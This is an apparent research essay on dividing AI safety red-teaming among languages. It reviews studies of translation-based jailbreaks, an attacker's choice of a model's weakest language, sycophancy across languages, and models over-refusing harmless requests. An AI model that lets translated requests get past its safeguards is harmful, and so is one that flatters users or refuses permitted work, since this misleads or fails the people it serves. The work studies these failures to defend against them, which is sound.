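The European Union now requires some of this information from social networks. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report the staff they assign to content moderation in each official EU language, and indicators of the moderation's accuracy in each. These reports cover inputs and, in part, outcomes, but not for languages such as Hindi or Amharic, which are not official in the EU.

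California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to list the languages that a new frontier model supports, but not the languages in which they tested its safety. A developer could therefore list 50 supported languages and test its model's responses to harmful requests in only seven.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the form includes a question about language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as multilingual, with strong coverage of English and substantial amounts of data in the EU's official languages and others. The answer gives no percentages, and the question does not cover safety tests.

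Neither the California law's list of supported languages nor the EU's training-data summary sets a minimum number of languages for safety testing. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, come closer by recognising the need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

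## Do failures differ enough between groups, and do fixes carry over?

Dividing beds among countries by population did badly in the Ebola model because need was very unequal and a bed in one country did nothing for the others. Safety testing resembles that case only if failure rates differ widely between groups and a fix for one group does little for the rest.

### A gap that has mostly closed in the largest models

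In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards with 79% of them. A request counted as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate in a single language was lower. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the rate for the English originals was under 1%. Also in 2023, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

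In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Lee, Maurya and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses, an average of two per prompt from each model. The models gave harmful answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With so many responses, a gap of 2.3 points would normally be significant, so the test probably counted each prompt once instead of each response. Either way, the gap is far smaller than in 2023.

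The average hides large differences between models. A positive number means that the model failed more often in the low-resource languages.

| Developer | Gap in failure rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 −0.2, o4-mini −0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 −0.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro +2.8, Gemma-2-9B +0.7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 −1.1, Llama 3.1-8B +17.4 |
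| Alibaba | Qwen 3 −1.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 −1.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 −0.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 +8.8 |
| LG | EXAONE 3.5-7.8B +9.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gap between languages is within one point for all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points. Three models account for the whole average gap, and the other ten together failed very slightly less often in the low-resource languages. Two of the three, Llama 3.1-8B and EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, are small models from 2024, although the paper describes all 13 as releases from 2025 and 2026. The third, Mistral Large 3, is large and recent, so a recent release date does not guarantee equal protection across languages.

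Koyejo and colleagues ran the same prompts on 16 models from five developers, in 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt. Twenty-two of the configurations failed most in English, but the pattern depended on the developer. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. The Grok models failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of this, because only about 2% of the Grok models' answers showed that the model had not understood the prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that its model's weakest language is the one with the least data.

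### Smaller languages

Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have at least tens of millions of speakers, and several of the models in these two studies handle them well. Results for languages with less digital text are worse and harder to interpret.

The tests by Anyanwu and colleagues in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin show both problems. The rates below come from a sample of 120 answers per model and language, so differences of less than about ten points could be chance.

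| Model | Failure rate, English | Failure rate, Yoruba | Failure rate, Pidgin | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

The average failure rate was 26% in English, 19% in Yoruba and 31% in Pidgin. Yoruba looks safest only because several models could not follow the requests. Qwen3 32B understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%, so its 1% failure rate is due almost entirely to poor comprehension. A developer that divided red-teaming by measured failure rates would test very little in Yoruba, and the next version of the model might understand the language much better but still lack safeguards in it. Better comprehension doesn't have to bring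 more failures, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and had a low failure rate in all three languages.

All six models are now old. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested a somewhat newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported that it refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. The design is too weak to support these figures. With only 14 prompts per language, the standard error is about 13 points. The English prompts were blunt, while the others had a cultural or historical framing, so language was not the only difference. The scoring program searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have counted a refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

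Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, also varies by language. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, then checked which the model rated more probable. The models preferred the agreeing reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in five languages almost absent from their training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The gap was about as wide for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. This method avoids confusing bad grammar with bad judgement, but it only compares two prepared replies, and a model might write something else if left to answer freely.

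### What gaps of this size would cost

The three-language example with six units of effort shows roughly how much these differences matter. Its large, medium-sized and small languages have 60%, 30% and 10% of the users. The table uses the measured failure rates as the harm per user before the next round of testing, and assumes that no fix carries over between languages.

| Failure rates | Harm left, best division | Harm left, in proportion to users | Rise in remaining harm | Price of fairness |
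|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as high in the two smaller languages, as in 2023 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 49% | 7% |
| Equal, roughly as in the newest large models | 10.6 | 12.1 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.8 times as high in the largest language, as with Grok | 12.9 | 13.4 | 4% | 0.3% |

When a model fails most in its largest language, proportional allocation is close to the best division. Equal shares would leave 20.0 units of harm, 55% more than the best division. The case against proportional allocation was therefore much stronger for the models of 2023 than for the leading models released since. It remains strong for models with gaps like those of Llama 3.1-8B, and may be strong for any model in languages that MultiJail does not cover.

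### What translated prompts miss

Nearly all these rates come from prompts written in English and then translated, sometimes poorly. Koyejo and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of MultiJail's prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had noticeable problems. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". These errors produced some extreme results, but they explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt difficulty that remained after accounting for the difficulty of the English version and of the language overall.

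Cultural differences may explain more. Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme results, native speakers found that 12 either referred to something foreign, such as an American institution, or seemed less threatening in their culture. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is.

A translated test can also miss harms that no English author thought of. In Nigerian Pidgin, requests for stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic, regional, religious and gender groups drew harmful answers most often, 44% of the time across the six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, in 11 categories that include abuse within families and academic pressure. Even these prompts may understate the risk, because they use standard Albanian and leave out dialect and slang. The paper gives no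 failure rates, so it cannot show whether prompts written in Albanian find more faults than translated ones.

The evidence from Korean is mixed. Lee and colleagues wrote 670 prompts tied to particular places or institutions and tested each in four versions, in English or Korean and with American or Korean details. They scored answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more dangerous content. Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points, and switching from American to Korean details lowered it by about 4. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2026) that found the opposite effect for local details, with more failures on prompts adapted to Korea than on direct translations.

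The Korean scores were probably lower partly because the testers had refined the original prompts in English against American models. When Lee and colleagues replaced the elaborate prompts with short, plain requests, the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while the five open models not developed in Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. The weaknesses that testers had found by refining prompts in English were partly specific to English. Testers who put the same effort into Korean from the start might find different weaknesses.

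Translating a general task into Korean took 10 to 25 minutes, while adapting one with local references took 30 to 60. Testers can therefore prepare fewer than half as many local prompts in the same time, so local prompts are the better use of that time only if each reveals about 2.4 to 3 times as many faults as a translated one.

### Who judges and who tests

People from different groups do not always agree on what is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues describe research by Sap and colleagues (2022), which found that annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in online posts attacking Black people and more in posts written in African American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used sets of labelled posts were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People were significantly less likely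 to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its probable dialect.

These studies concern posts written by people, and raters may differ more or less about a chatbot's answers. If they differ in the same way, a model's measured failure rate for a group depends partly on who rates the answers. A developer could then give a group too few testing hours because the developer's raters missed harm that the group's members would notice.

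Automated graders have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues compared 14 of them with human experts, and most agreed with the experts less often on Korean prompts than on the original English ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, which filter harmful messages, in 11 languages. The more capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in nine of the languages, but all five stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability.

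There is less evidence on whether testers from a group find different faults than outsiders do. Anyanwu and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues (2026), who had local people in Nigeria and Ghana red-team image generators. The participants found harms that safety frameworks built in Western countries were not designed to detect. To divide testing hours between groups, a developer would also need to know how many of those harms outsiders would have found in the same time.

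### Do fixes carry over?

When testers find a fault, a developer often trains the model further on examples of better answers. Whether training in one language protects users of another depends on the languages and the model.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used examples in 12 European languages to train models to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Training in English alone was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the kinds of harm the English examples covered. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on a multilingual test of knowledge. Microsoft's red team, however, had seen English safety training carry over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, so results differ even among widely used languages.

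*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) shows that how well safety training carries over between languages can depend heavily on the model and the test. After safety training in high-resource languages only, Gemma-2-9B still gave harmful answers to 1.16% of the prompts in one multilingual test, and Qwen3-8B to 5.88%. On MultiJail, a harder test, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39%. A developer that used only the first test would have thought the training carried over much better than it did.

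Older research cited by Faruna suggests that fixes carry over only partly between languages. Training on human feedback reduced harmful answers by about 45% in high-resource languages and about 20% in low-resource ones. The results on sycophancy fit this pattern, as the protection in Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, extended little beyond the languages its developers had worked on. The model agreed with users no more often in low-resource languages, a group that includes Hindi and Tamil, than in high-resource ones. But in the five languages almost absent from training, it had the widest gap of the six models, at 36 points.

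Other researchers have looked for transfer inside the models. A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and the average difference between its representations of harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction that researchers associate with refusing. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated this direction in English (r_en) and the matching difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili (r_ℓ). They measured how much of the English signal remained with

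(r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

At 100%, harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. At 0%, they don't move it along that direction, and at negative values they move it the opposite way.

With translated prompts, the result was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural wording was not the main cause.

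This result suggests that transfer is weak but doesn't measure it directly, because the researchers examined the models' internal states rather than their answers. A model could refuse in Hausa through some mechanism that the English direction doesn't capture. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study compares the four languages only with English, so it doesn't show how much of the signal a well-protected language such as French would keep.

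*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) makes the contrary case that languages share one refusal direction. The researchers took refusal directions from English and three other languages, and tested whether removing them changed how models responded to harmful prompts in other languages. The claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably.

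*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) counts a language as safety-aligned if the model refuses harmful prompts in it at a high rate and consistently complies with few. The small models in the African study may well fail this test in Twi or Hausa, in which case the two results don't conflict. Models could refuse in the same way across the languages they already protect well, but have no clear way of refusing in the languages that most need protection.

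Developers can improve transfer as well as rely on it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues (2026) that trains a model to represent the same request similarly in many languages, without needing example answers in each. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates to produce safety training data in 60 languages, with cultural details added. If such methods work, developers would do more good by spending some of the money for testing small languages on making fixes carry over between languages.

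### How transfer changes the best division

Let t be the share of a fix that carries over to every other language, and X the total effort. Under the exponential law, the harm left in language i is then

Hᵢ × e^(−tX) × e^(−(1 − t)xᵢ)

The middle term is the protection that every language receives no matter where the developer spends the effort. Only the last term depends on how the effort is divided. If t = 1, the last term is always 1, so the division makes no difference. If t = 0, each language needs its own testing.

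The table uses the original example, in which harm per user is 1, 2 and 6 and each language starts with 60 units of harm.

| How much of a fix carries over | Equal shares | In proportion to users | 90%, 5%, 5% | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4 | 44.5 | 89.2 | 24.4 |
| 10%, between all languages | 16.3 | 27.0 | 50.5 | 16.3 |
| 50%, between all languages | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
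| 100%, between all languages | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50%, from the largest language only | 14.1 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Transfer of 10% cuts the price of proportional allocation from 13% to about 7%, and transfer of 50% cuts it to 0.4%. Even at 50%, proportional shares leave 19% more harm than equal shares do.

The order reverses in the last row, where fixes made in the largest language carry over to the others but fixes made in the others don't carry back. The best plan there is to do all the testing in the largest language, and equal shares do worst. Suppose each of n other languages gets a fraction s of the benefit of every fix made in English. An hour of English testing is then worth s hours to each of them, while an hour divided evenly among them gives each 1/n of an hour. English testing protects them better than testing them directly whenever s is more than 1/n, which is only 5%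 for 20 languages.

This is probably the best argument for the present tilt towards English, but it applies only to faults that English shares. If a model repeats an insult that exists only in Pidgin, English testing will not find it. Koyejo and colleagues give a rough indication of how much is specific to a language. After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the prompts they analysed in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder for models to handle safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. As English testing removes shared faults, more of the faults left in other languages will be specific to them, and further English testing will help those languages less.

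A developer can measure transfer directly by fixing a set of faults in one language and running the same tests in the other languages before and after the fixes. This takes far fewer hours of skilled work than red-teaming each language separately. Transfer is probably higher between groups who share a language, such as older and younger users, because the fix is already in the right language. However, the evidence on African American English suggests that dialects could be an exception.

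### Transfer and contagion

If fixes for one group don't carry over to others, testing works like the Ebola model, in which extra beds in Guinea could not slow the outbreak in Sierra Leone. If they do, testing is closer to Joshi and colleagues' linked populations, where proportional shares of vaccine did best.

The comparison with epidemics holds only partly, because connections between regions spread the disease as well as the protection. An uncontrolled outbreak in one region endangers its neighbours, so they have a reason to want it treated. An unfixed fault in Yoruba does not create one in English, although attackers who can choose their language may exploit it. A developer can therefore neglect a language with little harm to its users if fixes carry over well from other languages, but if they carry over poorly, those users bear nearly all of the harm.

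Fixes do not always last. Lemofouet and colleagues report a finding by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) that training a model on a new language can weaken its existing safeguards, even when the training data are harmless. A developer that adds a language may therefore have to retest the languages it had already covered.

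## Does the cost remain when harm is measured differently?

Yin and Büyüktahtakın measured harm by adding up infections and funerals, a count that most people would accept. AI failures have no common unit. A chatbot might repeat a stereotype, reveal someone's address, help with a fraud or refuse a harmless medical question, and any total depends on how someone weighs these failures. The weights can change which division of testing is best and how much extra harm results from proportional allocation.

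The example with six units of testing effort shows how large these changes can be. In it, 60% of users speak a large language and face 1 unit of harm each before testing, 30% speak a medium-sized language and face 2 units each, and 10% speak a small language and face 6 units each. There is no transfer between languages.

### Counting every harmful answer equally

The simplest measure is the number of harmful answers users receive, regardless of content. As before, equal shares are best by this measure, and proportional shares have a price of fairness of 13%.

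Developers usually have failure rates on test prompts, not counts of harmful conversations. If a developer runs the same prompts in every language and averages the results, a failure in the small language counts as much as one in the large language, although it affects a sixth as many people. The division that minimises this average gives the languages 1.2, 1.9 and 3.0 units of effort and leaves the same failure rate in all three. Proportional shares leave an average almost four times as high, and their price of fairness is 34%. The best division can therefore depend on whether the developer weights the same test results by number of users.

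### Weighting harm by its severity

Researchers who count serious failures more heavily must assign weights, and they choose very different ones. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a method for scoring bias in language models, gives a weight of 3 to tests from medicine, law, hiring and mental health. Tests from education, translation and recommendations get 2, and tests of news summaries and general chatbots get 1. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that these categories involve subjective judgement.

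*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe errors. It counts both recommending a harmful treatment and failing to recommend a necessary one as errors. The researchers picked weights that kept the ranking of models stable, but a stable ranking doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Other scales only rank answers. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the result could be and how likely it is. The scale doesn't set how many "low" answers equal one "high" answer, so a developer cannot add them up without choosing weights.

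Weighting failures by severity changes the best division of testing only if severity differs between languages. If every language has the same mix of mild and severe failures, weighting multiplies all the totals by the same number. If failures in the large language are on average three times as serious as elsewhere, the best division gives that language 2.7 of the six units, and the price of proportional shares falls from 13% to 5%. If failures in the small language are three times as serious instead, the price rises to 28%. When the factor is 24 rather than three, the price is under 1% if the more serious failures are in the large language and 49% if they are in the small one.

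There is little evidence about which case is closer to the truth, because most multilingual tests record only whether an answer was harmful. Lee and colleagues also scored how dangerous the answers were, and found lower scores in Korean than in English.

Weighting test scores sometimes changes model rankings less than reported. In Mekky and colleagues' comparison of eight models, a plain average of all 12 published scores gives almost the same order as the weighted average, with only two pairs of closely matched models swapping places. They report that their weights substantially changed the ranking, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place, but the scores they label "unweighted" match each model's result on a single test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.

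The same answer can also do more harm to one person than to another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm for a particular user on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice to take on a large debt gets the top rating if the user has no income. By this measure, a model that fails equally often in two languages can do more harm per user in one of them, because its speakers are poorer or have fewer other places to get advice. To measure this, a developer would need to know about the users as well as the model.

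### Attackers who can choose their language

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud or a weapon can translate the request into the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest, then translate the answer back. The victims need not speak that language. For this kind of misuse, harm therefore depends on the least protected language rather than on a sum across all languages.

Suppose each language starts with the same number of exploitable faults, and call that level of weakness 1. Proportional shares reduce the small language's weakness to only 0.55, while equal shares reduce every language's weakness to 0.14. Equal shares are the best division here, and the price of proportional shares is 48%. If the small language starts weaker than the others, the best division gives it more than a third of the effort.

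Misuse of this kind can dominate total harm even when ordinary failures are included. Suppose it would do 180 units of harm before testing, as much as all other failures together, and that this harm falls at the same rate as the weakness of the weakest language. After testing, the combined harm is 49 units with equal shares and 143 with proportional ones.

Game theorists have studied a similar problem. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) describes the weakest-link game, in which a defender and an attacker each spread resources over several points, and the defender succeeds only by committing more than the attacker at every point. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives the best strategies. The defender picks a random amount, so that the attacker cannot predict it, and commits that amount at every point. The attacker puts everything into one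 point picked at random.

To keep the attacker's chance of success at or below 50%, the defender needs at least n times the attacker's resources, where n is the number of points to defend. With 20 equally exposed languages, a developer would need 20 times the attacker's resources. Adding a language to a model could therefore increase the risk to people who will never use that language. The game is only a rough guide to testing, though, because the side that commits more resources to a point wins it outright, whereas testing removes faults gradually.

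Equal shares also waste testing if some languages are of no use to an attacker. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) describes security games in which the attacker can observe the defences before choosing among targets of different value. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (2019) compared several defences in a game of this type. The equilibrium strategy, in which neither side can gain by changing its plan, protected only the targets that were attractive to the attacker and covered fewer targets than almost any other strategy tested.

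A language is unattractive to attackers when the chatbot cannot give competent help in it. Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of harmful requests in Yoruba, so an attacker would gain little by writing in Yoruba. A developer could reasonably leave such a language out of tests for weapons or cyberattacks, but would have to check again whenever the model improved.

The weakest language can also be English. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested open models on 200 harmful requests, first in English and then translated into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English requests and an average of 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% in English and an average of 5.3% in translation, so an attacker would do better using English with this model than a typical other language. A developer therefore has to find out which language is weakest before protecting it.

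### The worst-off users

Proportional shares do badly under max-min fairness. Each user of the small language still faces 3.3 units of harm, compared with 0.8 under equal shares. Giving the three languages 1.2, 1.9 and 3.0 units of effort equalises the remaining harm at 0.31 per user, which is the best possible result for the worst-off group.

Equalising harm in this way leaves 31.0 units of harm in total, more than the 24.4 under the least-harm allocation but well below the 44.5 under proportional shares. Proportional shares therefore do worse than either alternative on both total harm and equality. They benefit only users of the large language, who face 0.03 units each instead of 0.14 with equal shares or 0.31 with equal harm.

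Outcome equity can leave more total harm than proportional input. This happened in the earlier example with 6,000 tester hours, because equalising harm per user took nearly all the testing away from the language with four-fifths of the users.

An average can look acceptable while one group does badly. In their training experiment, Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two Llama models whose safeguards someone else had already removed. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered after refusal training with examples in different sets of languages:

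| Model and training examples | Average of 12 languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, English only | 5.1% | 19.8% (Slovenian) |
| Llama 70B, equal numbers in 12 languages | 0.5% | 1.5% (Slovenian) |
| Llama 8B, English only | 2.5% | 6.2% (Latvian) |
| Llama 8B, equal numbers in 12 languages | 3.5% | 9.2% (Slovak) |

According to the paper's text, the balanced examples gave the lowest rates for both models, but its table shows this only for the larger one. The balanced set also had 12 times as many examples as the English set, so the experiment varied both the amount of training and how it was divided.

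Finding the worst-off group takes more tests than estimating an average. Even when every language has the same true failure rate, chance will make some look worse than others. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true failure rate of 10%. With 100 tests in each, the average gap between the best and worst results was 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 tests it was still 4.6. Reliably detecting one language whose rate is five percentage points higher than the others takes about 800 tests in every language, and a developer who wants separate results for fraud, self-harm and weapons needs that many for each category. After a small test, a developer may direct effort to a language that looks worst only by chance.

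### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Max-min fairness counts only the harm to the worst-off group. A less extreme view, which philosophers call prioritarianism, counts harm to everyone but gives more weight to people who are worse off. One simple version squares each user's harm before adding it up, so a user with 6 units of harm counts 36 times as much as a user with 1.

| Division of effort | Total harm | Total of squared harm |
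|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 24.4 | 9.9 |
| Equal remaining harm per user | 31.0 | 9.6 |
| Best for squared harm (1.6, 1.9, 2.5) | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| In proportion to users | 44.5 | 111.8 |

Equalising harm leaves 27% more harm than equal shares if every unit counts the same, but 3% less if harm is squared. The division that minimises squared harm leaves only 7% more total harm on the ordinary measure than the minimum. Proportional shares do much worse when harm is squared, with a price of fairness of 20%, because they leave so much harm with a few people.

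Priority can also favour proportional shares if "worse off" refers to people's lives as a whole and not only to the harm they suffer from a chatbot. Speakers of a large language may be poorer or in worse health than speakers of a small one. If each unit of harm to users of the large language therefore counts four times as much as a unit elsewhere, the price of proportional shares falls to 3%, and they do about as well as equal shares. With any weight above about 4.1, they do better. At a weight of four, the best division for the weighted total still gives the large language just under half the effort instead of 60%.

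### Refusing harmless requests

A model also fails people when it over-refuses, either by turning down a harmless request or by giving a weaker answer than it could. For example, someone who asks how to "kill" a frozen program might get a warning about violence instead of help. Safety work can make this worse, so a measure that counts only harmful answers may make extra safety training look better than it is.

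In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages. They compared four open models with copies altered to remove the models' tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model answered 1,800 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, 300 each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful.

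The "Safety Cost" is the altered copy's win rate, so 50% means that neither version was more helpful overall. The researchers also measured how often the original models answered harmful requests. The table compares English with the average of the other five languages:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, others | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
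| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 18% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.7% | 5.2% | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 13.1% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.7% | 7.0% | 57% | 47% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that most of the other languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and a greater loss of usefulness, but only nine of the 20 combinations of model and language meet the paper's definition, some by small margins. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 had a clear gap in usefulness but similar protection across languages, while Llama 3.3 had a clear gap in protection but almost none in usefulness.

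That definition can also mislead, because it measures protection by how much the harmful answers fell from the altered copy to the original. By this standard, Thai has weaker protection than English in Qwen2.5, even though the model answered a smaller share of harmful requests in Thai (3.2%) than in English (6.7%).

The study's baseline makes "loss" hard to interpret. For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the average Safety Cost was below 50% in every language, so the judge usually preferred the model with its safety training intact. The alteration that stopped the copies' refusals probably also damaged them. The study does establish that, for these two models, the safety-trained version had a smaller advantage outside English.

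Several checks suggest that this difference is real. On prompts that did not look dangerous, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma 3 and from 11 to about zero for Qwen2.5, so it appears mostly on borderline requests. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the gaps by about 30%. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge in 88% to 93% of the cases where both picked a winner.

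Refusals explain part of the gap. Gemma 3 refused 22% of the hardest prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese. On easier prompts, the difference came mainly from answers with fewer practical steps or narrower coverage, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

Users who get weaker protection do not always face over-refusal as well. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones.

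Whether more safety work increases over-refusal depends on how developers do it. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports two stages of training with examples in 44 languages. In Olmo 3 7B, training on model answers cut compliance with harmful requests from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 2.7% to 28.4%. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers brought these refusals down only to 19.8%. In Apertus 8B, the two stages together lowered compliance with harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4% and refusals of harmless ones from 10.3% to 6.3%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals in both models may have been justified.

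If each unit of safety effort in a language adds 0.05 units of over-refusal harm for every user there, the price of proportional shares in the three-language example rises from 13% to 17%. Equal shares add 10 units of over-refusal harm in total, while proportional shares add 13.8 because they put more effort into languages with more users.

Proportional shares would do better than equal shares if safety work caused far more over-refusal in the small language than elsewhere. Moving from proportional to equal shares prevents 24.8 units of harm in the small language and adds a net 4.7 in the other two. To reverse the result, the extra work in the small language would have to cause more than 20.1 units of over-refusal harm, about four-fifths of the harm it prevents there. How likely that is depends on how many unhelpful answers someone considers as bad as one dangerous answer.

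### Harm that nobody counts

Every measure of harm needs reliable counts, but these are often least reliable in the languages that get the least testing. Developers learn about some failures from user complaints and moderators' reports, but people may not complain if the reporting form is in a language they cannot read. Facebook's experience in Myanmar shows the danger of treating few detected problems as a sign of safety. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence there.

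Automated judges also miss harm, which makes a model look safer than it is. In the AI safety institutes' joint exercise, Vij and colleagues found that the judge model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers. The problem therefore affects languages with plenty of digital text, such as Japanese and Mandarin, as well as low-resource ones.

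Researchers seldom check for such errors in smaller languages. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found 650 papers in a large language-technology archive that mentioned models as judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge model. The review warns that judges often overestimate how well models perform in low-resource languages.

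High agreement between verdicts can be misleading. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same answers in six languages. One judge's verdicts on the safety of advice in fields such as finance agreed perfectly across languages, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict. Another judge's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, yet scored only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe and the other judges did not, so the choice of judge could change the total measured harm more than any division of testing would. The judges were more consistent about violence and other obvious harms.

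Some judges do reasonably well outside English. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual reviewers checked GPT-4o's safety verdicts on 3,000 answers from a test in South Asian languages. Agreement averaged 0.63 across languages on a similar chance-corrected scale, and many of the disagreements involved borderline answers.

Undercounting can hide the cost of proportional shares completely. In the three-language example, suppose the developer notices all the harm in the two larger languages but only some of it in the small one:

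| Share of harm noticed in the small language | Harm counted, equal shares | Harm counted, proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.4 | 44.5 |
| A quarter | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| A tenth | 17.1 | 14.9 |

When the developer notices a quarter of the harm, proportional shares seem only 8% worse than equal ones, although they leave 83% more harm. If it notices less than about 19%, proportional shares seem better. Gaps in reporting and judging compound, so if users report half of the harm and a judge recognises half of what they report, the developer counts only a quarter.

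A judge can also flag harmless answers as harmful, and these errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of them but also flags 3% of harmless answers. The measured failure rate is then 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless. If the judge makes more of these mistakes in one language, a developer may send testers there unnecessarily.

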